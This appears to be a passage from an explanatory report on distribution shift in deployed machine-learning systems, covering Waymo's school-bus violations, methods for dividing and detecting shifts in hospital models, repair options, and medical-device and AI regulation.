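Some faults exist from the first day, like the Epic sepsis model's reliance on signs that a doctor had already acted. To check for such a fault, an analyst can take the test the model did badly on and repeat it with the original data. If the model does just as badly, the data haven't shifted, and the developer's own test was too easy.

A badly chosen label can make a model's accuracy appear to drop even when the patients are the same. Suppose 100 patients meet a clinical definition of sepsis, but the hospital bills only 60 of them for it. A model trained on the bills catches 54 of those 60 and 6 of the other 40. It has caught 90% of the cases according to the bills and 60% according to the clinical definition. A researcher who used the clinical definition at a new hospital might wrongly attribute the 30-point drop to a difference between the hospitals.

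Engineers can test whether a software change caused the trouble by replaying recorded data. They run the new version on recordings from before the trouble and the old version on recordings from during it. If the new version fails on both sets of recordings and the old version on neither, the software change is the cause. If both versions fail only on the recent recordings, the world has probably changed.

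People who respond to a model's predictions can also select the cases in which it is wrong. Homeowners did this if they accepted Zillow's offers when they were too high and refused them when they were too low. Retraining on newer sales would not remove this kind of shift. A company can look for it by comparing the homes it bought with those whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else.

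Finally, a sound prediction can lead to a poor decision. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but drove on. In such cases, the analyst should first compare the logged predictions with what happened, then look at how the system acted on them.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. One car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

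In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The software already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on.

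The change came from Waymo's own software release; the buses, the roads and the law were the same as before. Data about new streets or new kinds of bus would not have corrected it. In a narrow sense, the release did cause a distribution shift, because one part of the software began sending different predictions to the part that decides when to make way.

The dates suggest that the main cause was the software release, as Waymo says, rather than the return of school buses after the summer. Schools in Texas and Georgia reopen in August, so Waymo's cars would have met many more school buses in September than in July, and violations could have risen even with the old software. But if the buses had been the main cause, the violations should have started about a month earlier than they did. The first event Waymo attributes to the release happened on 22 September, and the 12 citations it links to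 the fault run from 25 September to 14 November.

This evidence is weaker because Waymo decided which events to link to the release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents in Atlanta since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. All 3,067 affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo reported no collisions.

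### Violations after the fix

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The unfinished rollout can't explain the later cases, which raised the district's total from 20 on 1 December to 24 by mid-January.

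Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. Human drivers illegally pass the city's school buses more than 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's cars accounted for a tiny share of the violations. But an official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) said that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A robotaxi's driving changes after a ticket only if engineers find and correct the fault.

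At least some of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The August release had no obvious role in this violation.

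A third problem may have been that the cars sometimes misread unfamiliar lights. That would be closer to covariate shift, and more examples could help. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

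In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction had worked and to look for the causes of the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

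Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the year after. Then 60% came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. A proper test would also need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period and the cause of each violation. If remote assistants caused most of the later violations, the software fix could have worked perfectly and still left children at risk.

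### Dividing a rise in error

Once an analyst has ruled out the other causes, the remaining rise in error can come from a changed mix of inputs or from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. With 80% easy cases, its total error is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

At a new site, half the cases are hard. If the model is still as accurate on each type, its error should be

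0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

If the measured error is 16%, the new mix explains 4.5 of the 8 extra percentage points, and the other 3.5 come from a changed relation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. With r₀(x) for the model's average error on input x at the old site and r₁(x) for its average error on the same input at the new one,

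rise in error = (average r₀ over new inputs − average r₀ over old inputs) + average of (r₁ − r₀) over new inputs

The second term is a remainder, so it can include the effects of other causes. If the hard cases at the new site are harder in some way that nobody recorded, the formula counts this as a changed relation. It would also count a new definition of the outcome, or a faulty software update between the two measurements, as a changed relation. Because the calculation compares two results, it does not detect a fault that harms both equally.

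The split also depends on which change the analyst applies first. In the example, the extra 3.5 points could come entirely from hard cases, if their error rate rose from 20% to 27%. An analyst who first applied the new error rates to the old mix would then get 9.4%, and would attribute 1.4 points to the changed relation and 6.6 to the mix. If the error rate on both types had risen by 3.5 points, the order would make no difference.

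Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the changed relation between inputs and outcomes on a shared mix of cases, to avoid favouring either site. The mix gives most weight to inputs that are common at both. To build it, they train a second model to predict which site each case came from, and give the most weight to cases it can't classify confidently. In the example, the shared mix is about 68% easy cases and 32% hard ones.

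| How the analyst divides the 8 points | Changed mix | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Change the relation first | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Use the shared mix | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Cai and colleagues further divide the effect of the mix into two parts. The first, from the old mix to the shared one, is large when the new site has more of the hard cases that the model has already seen. The second, from the shared mix to the new one, is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. They accept that the boundary between these parts is somewhat arbitrary.

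All of these calculations require recorded outcomes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows why with an extreme test that swapped the labels on the test data but left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but a detector that used only the inputs generally detected no change. The calculation by Cai and colleagues needs only enough outcomes to measure the model's accuracy, which can be far fewer than are needed to train a new model.

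The comparison also fails where the two sites have no inputs in common. If a car has never driven in snow, there is no old error rate for snowy roads. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proposes pairing each new input with similar old ones and comparing their outcomes. This gives a definite answer even without overlap. But the paired inputs are not identical, so their outcomes can differ even if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. The measure would count that difference as concept shift.

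A small fall in average accuracy can also hide a large fall for some groups. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. That difference could be a fall of 20 points for a tenth of the patients and no change for the rest. Their method tests whether accuracy has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large group, then looks for the variables that could explain the fall.

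### Which kind dominates, and what to repair

In tables of records, a changed relation between inputs and outcome seems to account for more of the lost accuracy than a change in the inputs themselves. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method of Cai and colleagues to census and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of settings in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss. A 2025 revision of the study again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift, and that methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

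The likely reason is that tables leave out information that affects the outcome. Two people with the same age, job and education can have different chances of a high income because of local conditions that no column records. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a changed mix should be more common with images. Images in which fog or glare hides that information are exceptions.

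Liu and colleagues counted only large losses in their 87% figure, and nearly all their comparisons were between places. In their main example of change over time, a model of public health insurance moved from 2010 to 2017 data, and the changed relation explained only 13% of a 6.4-point loss. The figure is therefore better evidence about a model that moves to a new state than about one that is used for years in the same hospital.

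*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2, a large, newer pretrained model for tables, with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Both were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift, and XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 on both kinds. The two groups contained different datasets, though, so the models may have been less accurate under concept shift partly because those prediction tasks were harder.

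The kind of shift matters because different shifts need different repairs, and some repairs take much more work than others. Cai and colleagues trained models to predict who has a job, using census data with known differences between the training and target populations.

| Problem | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many young people in the training data | Give older people's records more weight | 69% | 80% |
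| No one over 25 in the training data | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Education missing, and its levels differ between states | Add education to the original data | 61% | 70% |

Reweighting takes almost no work, but it can't help if the training data contain no older people. In the last row, the model moved from West Virginia to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Reweighting the old records could not have supplied the missing column. Liu and colleagues had a similar result when they used a model trained on Californian data to predict incomes in Puerto Rico. Its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, but by only 2.1 after they added a variable for how well people speak English.

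When nobody can identify the missing variable behind a concept shift, the usual response is to collect new outcomes and retrain the model, which can be slow and expensive. A fix for the wrong kind of shift can also backfire. Cai and colleagues examined a method that makes a satellite-image model treat old and new images as alike. The method reduced the performance loss caused by the change in the mix of images, but it increased the loss caused by the change in how images relate to their labels, so the model did no better overall.

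### The nine cases compared

None of the companies or regulators in the nine cases published a full breakdown of this kind, so the classifications below are partly inferred. The last column shows how strong the public evidence is that a shift was a main cause of the harm.

| Case | What changed | Kind of shift | Strongest rival explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Panic buying emptied shelves | Mainly concept | Empty shelves lower the found rate even if predictions are accurate | Moderate: the timing fits, but the prediction error is unknown |
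| Taobao sales | Discounts made shoppers readier to buy | Label, probably concept too | Late purchases missing from the newest data | Strong: tests of separate corrections and a live trial |
| Zillow | Growth in house prices slowed | Mainly concept | Managers raised the offers | Moderate for the slowdown, weak for its share of the loss |
| Epic sepsis alert | New hospitals, then COVID-19 patients | Covariate, possibly concept | Inputs that reflected doctors' own suspicions | Moderate for the extra alerts, weak for the low accuracy |
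| Medical image readers | Poorer photographs and X-rays from other hospitals | Covariate | A strict quality threshold, and a shortcut learned in training | Moderate for the photographs, weak for the X-rays |
| Hospital risk models | Treatments, patients and record codes | Concept and covariate | Studies compared different groups of patients | Strong for the new codes, moderate for the rest |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Glare, fog and dust | Covariate, if any | Camera images with too little information | Weak: NHTSA has not established a defect |
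| Waymo, floods and freeway works | Wetter cities and faster roads | Covariate, possibly label | Poor choices after the car had detected the hazard | Weak for the floods, moderate for the freeway works |
| Waymo, power cut | Dark traffic lights became common | Covariate | Too few remote helpers | Strong for the surge in requests, weak for any fall in accuracy |

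## Detecting a shift and responding to it

A team can watch for distribution shift by tracking a model's errors or by comparing its new inputs with old ones. Tracking errors requires true outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all. Comparing inputs doesn't require outcomes, but it often sets off alarms over harmless changes and can't detect a pure concept shift. The right response to an alarm depends on the kind of shift. Retraining is the best-known response, but changing the threshold or switching the model off for a week is sometimes cheaper and safer.

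### Tracking errors

To track errors, a team stores each prediction, waits for the outcome and compares the two. The wait was short for Instacart but lasted months for Zillow.

The number of outcomes matters as well as the delay. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a shift raises this to 13%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the team needs about 1,150 new outcomes for a 90% chance of detecting the rise. A ward that admits 20 patients a day would take about two months to collect them.

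Error tracking can be misleading even when outcomes arrive on time. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes hospitals that pay experts to check a small sample of cases. In an example adapted from the paper, a model is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women. Each month, experts check 90 men and 10 women, matching the mix of patients when the hospital designed the check, and measure an error rate of 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true error rate is 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%.

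Some hospitals avoid the expense by using software to extract diagnoses from doctors' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also affect this software, making the extracted diagnoses unreliable at the same time as the predictions they are used to check.

### A two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones, without using outcomes. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both batches came from the same source.

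In a small example, four earlier patients are aged 50, 54, 58 and 62, and four new ones are 66, 70, 74 and 78, so the average ages differ by 16 years. There are 70 ways to divide these eight people into two groups of four, and only two, the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped, give a gap that large. If the patients were divided at random, the chance of such a gap would therefore be 2 in 70, or about 0.03. Statisticians call this the p-value, and many teams set off an alarm when it falls below 0.05.

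*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chest X-rays. An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so the test needs extra steps.

1. Take 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones.
2. Use a trained network to turn each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, then compress these into the 64 combinations that vary most among the reference images.
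3. Put the 64 numbers through 256 randomly chosen wave-shaped functions, and average the results within each batch. The waves reveal changes that simple averages miss. If every old patient had a temperature of 37 °C, and half the new ones have 36 °C and half 38 °C, the average temperature is the same but the average height of a wave usually isn't.
4. Calculate the distance between the two batches. With φ(x) for the 256 wave values of image x, it is

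distance = ‖average φ(x) over old images − average φ(x) over new images‖²

5. Pool the 400 X-rays, divide them at random into two groups of 200 and calculate the distance again. Do this 999 times.
6. Count the random divisions whose distance is at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 999).

If 11 of the random divisions match or exceed the real distance, the p-value is 0.012 and the test raises an alarm. The distance in step 4 approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, which Kore and colleagues also used. When Badea and colleagues compared batches of unaltered reference images, the test raised one false alarm in 30 attempts for one X-ray model and two in 30 for another, about as many as expected with a 5% limit.

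### Harmless alarms and missed shifts

An alarm of this kind can correctly detect a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the model's output. If a score is the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 changes the inputs but not the score. Badea and colleagues made a similar change inside two X-ray networks. They changed the 1,024 numbers only in directions that don't affect the results of each network's last step, so all 18 outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error. The input test set off an alarm in all six trials, while the same kind of test applied to the outputs set off none.

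They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring them or changing the brightness. Across the two networks, the input test set off an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. But calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration, so an alarm doesn't show whether predictions have become worse or better.

Badea and colleagues looked for a signal that could predict the damage without outcomes. Movement in the average predicted probability best predicted a rise in the Brier score, with less than half the error of guessing the average damage. The input test was better at predicting losses in AUROC, so a team has to decide which kind of damage matters before it chooses what to monitor. These results come from artificial changes and from two networks that ranked the images only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. However, alarms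 over changes that didn't affect the outputs also occurred with two somewhat better networks.

Large samples also produce unhelpful alarms, because they let a test detect very small differences. If patients' ages typically vary by 20 years around the average, comparing 1,000 earlier patients with 1,000 new ones can detect a difference in average age of just under two years. With 100,000 in each group, the test can detect a difference of about two months, which is unlikely to matter. Frequent testing adds false alarms too, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 18 a year even if nothing changes.

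Concept shift causes the opposite failure. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had been vaccinated. If the model has no input for vaccination and the patients otherwise look the same, tests on its inputs and outputs would both miss the shift, because the same inputs produce the same predictions. Only comparing the predictions with actual deaths would reveal the shift, since fewer patients would die than the model predicted.

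Changes in the mix of patient groups are also hard to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) gives the example of an eye-screening system that developers test at many sites but that is used mainly in clinics with poor cameras. Every new photograph resembles some of the old ones, and the records may not include the feature that distinguishes the group.

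The table shows what each method should detect, given enough cases.

| Change | Tracking errors | Comparing inputs | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change in a way the model ignores | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Many more hard cases | Alarm once outcomes arrive | Alarm | Sometimes an alarm |
| Label shift | Alarm if the team tracks calibration | Alarm | Alarm |
| Pure concept shift | Alarm once outcomes arrive | No alarm | No alarm |

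### Chest X-rays around COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested these methods on a real shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. They used a model to check the X-rays for 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 from an earlier period, using both the images and the model's outputs, and tracked the model's AUROC over the same months.

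The AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but the two-sample test detected the disease's arrival and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The shift was obvious to radiologists because cloudy patches in both lungs, once uncommon, had become frequent, and fewer patients were coming in with other illnesses.

It is less clear whether the shift harmed anyone. The model may have remained accurate, since fluid around the lungs looks the same in 2020 as in 2019. Or AUROC may have been the wrong measure. It was averaged over 14 findings that didn't include COVID-19, so a model that couldn't detect the new disease could keep its old score. The outcomes also came from software that extracted findings from radiologists' reports. The study is good evidence that a steady AUROC doesn't rule out a shift, but it doesn't show that the model had become dangerous. Kore and colleagues recommend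 treating an alarm as a reason to evaluate the model again, which seems about right.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts to find out how large a change has to be to set off the alarm. Adding young adults until they made up an extra 5% of the sample set it off, but for inpatients or people over 65 it took 30%. They could not explain the difference. A hospital could therefore get an early warning about a change among its younger patients, but a late warning or none about a change among its older patients.

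Larger batches made shifts much easier to detect. With 4,000 images in each batch, the test detected a shift once images of men, chosen to create the shift, made up 40% of the new batch. With 500, it never came close to detecting one. The test did detect the shift caused by COVID-19 with batches of 500, so the disease must have changed the images and outputs considerably. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, and by then an alarm may be too late to help.

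Separate scores for each finding were more sensitive than the overall averages, which changed by less than 3% in the artificial shifts between hospital sites. But the separate scores were also noisy, and someone watching dozens of them fluctuate can easily miss an important change.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) also used the alarms to decide when to update a model. They had records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs that included laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

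Few patients die, and the outcome takes up to two weeks to arrive, so the researchers wanted a detector that didn't need to know who had died. They tested several on artificial shifts. The best one ran data from old and new patients through a network trained to predict death and compared the two sets of outputs, using the same distance measure as the X-ray tests. They then applied this detector to real differences between groups of patients and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

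| Difference | Did the test detect a shift? | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | No | Little difference |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| A more sensitive troponin test, for heart damage | No | Not reported |
| Fewer BNP tests, for heart failure | Yes | −0.12 for lung diseases, −0.26 for nervous-system diseases |
| Fewer D-dimer tests, for blood clots | Yes | −0.12 for lung diseases, −0.16 for digestive diseases |

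A new version of a test caused no detectable shift, but a drop in the number of tests doctors ordered did. The Pennsylvania cancer model had a similar weakness when patients had fewer blood tests during the pandemic. A hospital might well tell everyone who runs a model about a new troponin test without mentioning that doctors are ordering fewer D-dimers.

Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse when moved to academic ones. For patients under 65, the AUROC rose by 0.07 after such a move, but a second measure, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 0.26. A team that monitored only one of these measures could have reached the wrong conclusion.

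Some of the largest falls in the table may be partly due to chance. They concern single groups of diseases, some of them small, and the margins of error that Subasri and colleagues give reflect only the random starting point of each training run, not chance variation in which patients were in the group.

When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, the test found no shift. With 14-day windows, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long window gives the test more patients but can dilute a short, sharp change.

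The last part of the study simulated use from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. This is evidence that updating helped, but the size of the gain is unknown. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC improvement of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which is probably a misprint. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the study's separate results for groups of diseases.

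The researchers had to keep the updates fairly small, because when they trained for too long on new patients, the model began to fit quirks of the latest data and lost what it had learned from the older records.

### Choosing a response

Retraining is one of at least seven things a team can do about a shift. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) argues for combining several approaches, because each has different weaknesses, and for having some of them in place before anything goes wrong.

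| Response | Kind of shift it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Concept shift, or covariate shift towards unfamiliar cases | New outcomes, and a fresh round of testing |
| Recalibrating | Label shift, or a concept shift that changes everyone's risk by a similar factor | Some new outcomes; the ranking stays as it was |
| Changing the threshold | Label shift, or any sudden shift while new data come in | More missed cases or more false alarms |
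| Validating locally | Any shift between places | Local outcomes, and a delay before use |
| Narrowing where the system may work | Covariate shift towards conditions that are easy to recognise | Lost service |
| Handing over to people | Covariate shift towards rare or unreadable inputs | Staff time, and queues when many cases arrive together |
| Switching off | Any severe or unexplained shift | Every benefit of the model |

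Retraining can fix the widest range of problems, but old records can make the retrained model worse. In *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (2022), Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, who all worked for the sepsis-software company Dascena, simulated several shifts using data from 112,972 hospital stays. In one simulation, they changed the definition of sepsis partway through. A tree-based model retrained on a mixture of old and new labels mostly did worse than the model they had left unchanged. When they relabelled every record under the new definition, the retrained model finished with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the unchanged one.

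Relabelling works for a new definition because the old records contain the information needed to apply it. It can't work for a new treatment, since nobody can look up how a patient from 2015 would have fared on a drug from 2025. The team then has to drop the older records or give them less weight, losing data as Instacart did when it shortened its training window. If doctors have acted on the model's warnings, the newer records can be misleading too.

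The same study suggests that retraining helps most after a large disruption. In a simulated event like the pandemic, retraining raised the final AUROC from 0.811 to 0.868. With an ordinary covariate shift, the AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.874. Results for a second type of model, a neural network, were mixed.

**Recalibrating** keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. In the veterans' hospitals, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model still predicts 7.7% on average, a rough correction is to multiply each patient's odds by the ratio of the new average odds to the old:

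(0.062/0.938) ÷ (0.077/0.923) ≈ 0.79

A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 25%. A team needs far fewer outcomes for this correction than for retraining, because it estimates only one number. About 100 injuries, which would take some 1,600 admissions at the new rate, would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly 10% of its value. But the correction doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it couldn't have fixed the Boston sepsis network after the hospital changed its diagnosis codes.

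**Changing the threshold** has the same effect as recalibrating if the only decision is whether to raise an alarm. Suppose a model's predicted odds are all twice as high as they should be, and staff want an alarm at a true risk of 10%. They can either halve the odds or raise the threshold to 18%, and the same patients will set off the alarm. Changing only the threshold leaves the displayed probabilities wrong, which matters if a doctor reads them or a manager adds them up to forecast demand for beds. A team can change a threshold within minutes, as Instacart did for baby formula, so it is a useful first step while the cause is still unclear.

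**Validating locally** is the only response in the table that can come before any harm. The main difficulty is finding enough cases. If a model catches 90 of 100 patients with a disease, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Where 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must check about 5,000 patients to find those 100. The hospital can also use local records to improve the model. In Toronto, training the model further for each site's type of hospital improved results at six of the seven sites. But adding patients from community hospitals made the model worse at academic hospitals.

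**Restricting where a system is used** suits conditions that a company can identify from a map or a forecast. A company can easily keep a robotaxi off freeways, but it has to predict which roads will flood to keep the car off those. Restrictions can also take a service away from the people who need it most. For example, a hospital might stop using a model for elderly patients because it performs badly for them.

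**Handing difficult cases to people** works when those cases are rare and spread out. In Thailand, a rejected photograph meant another trip for the patient, and during the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of cars needed help from the same few people. The system must also detect in time that it needs help, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's detector does this.

**Switching off** a model requires someone with the authority to do it, but no diagnosis of the shift. Michigan's hospitals had or found such a person in April 2020, but others may not. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), based on interviews, found that drift was a common complaint and that responsibility for monitoring was often unclear. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, advises hospitals to decide before they buy how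 they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). How much is lost by switching off depends on what replaces the model. If doctors have come to rely on the model, the old routine may work less well than it once did.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The Toronto study's results favour retraining after an alarm over retraining on a fixed schedule, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Subasri and colleagues appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months of data that they used to compare the methods, which would make the best method look better than it is. Those settings also included an update interval of 120 days, so retraining after an alarm may have differed less from a fixed schedule than the name suggests.

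Each false alarm also creates work, because someone must test the retrained model before it goes back into use. With a daily test and a limit of 5%, a team would expect about 27 false alarms in 18 months. Subasri and colleagues got the best results with a limit of 1%, which would produce five or six false alarms over the same period.

Scheduled retraining doesn't have to be frequent. Rahmani and colleagues concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be enough for predicting sepsis. In the 2026 study of emergency visits in Perth, retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six. A shop whose customers' preferences change within days would need to retrain much more often.

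The strongest argument for retraining on a fixed schedule is that alarms based on inputs or outputs miss pure concept shift. A hospital that retrained only after such an alarm could use an outdated model for years while a better treatment halved the death rate. Alarms, however, can prompt a faster response. If a team retrains only every six months and a sudden shift comes at a random moment, the next update is on average three months away. It therefore makes sense to use both a fixed schedule for slow changes and an alarm for abrupt ones.

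An alarm doesn't supply the outcomes needed to retrain a model. The Toronto model could learn from a new group of patients after two weeks, but for many models the outcomes take longer to arrive. In those cases, an early alarm is mainly useful for prompting a simpler response in the meantime, such as raising the threshold.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections only partly support the idea that large pretrained models need less retraining because they have learned from more varied examples. The radiology models needed fewer local examples, which makes each update easier but doesn't necessarily mean fewer updates. TabPFN v2 performed no better under shift than ordinary decision trees.

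Pretraining can prepare a model for a camera or an accent that it would otherwise not have been trained on, but data from before a new treatment cannot include that treatment's results. None of these studies tested the limits of pretraining directly, by following a large pretrained model and a small one through the same years, with and without updates.

Many medical products now rely on a large general model from another company, which may update it at any time. Such an update could change a hospital's predictions even if its patients, doctors and records stayed the same. In August 2026 the US regulator asked whether device makers should monitor that underlying model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

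### Rules for medical devices, cars and high-risk systems

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. A maker could need new permission each time it retrains its model. Since 2024 the agency has recommended a way to avoid this, most recently in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker submits a plan with the device. In it, the maker must describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

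This suits shifts that a maker can foresee, such as new scanners or a gradual change in patients. It helps less with unexpected shifts, because the exemption covers only repairs included in the plan.

The FDA has been slower to settle how makers should detect a shift. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies and hospitals how they measure performance in use, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when a device gets worse. It mentioned drift but set no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. Guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. The agency lists the final version among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

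Better evidence may come from hospitals. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to collect 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in use and publish the results in an online tool. ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, so most will not have this kind of outside check for some time.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA generally steps in after a defect has appeared. The main remedy is a recall, which can spread a software correction to a whole fleet within weeks. But the correction comes after incidents have happened and may not end them, as Waymo found with closed freeway lanes.

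The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and some AI in regulated products. The guide *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that the company supplying such a system must actively collect and review data on how the system performs in use. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents.

The European Union has postponed most of the rules for these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before many of the rules were due to start. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

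Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the monitoring rules in Articles 72 and 73 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to suppliers of some AI systems in products, apparently because the postponement covers a different part of the Act. This may change little in practice before 2028, since the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.
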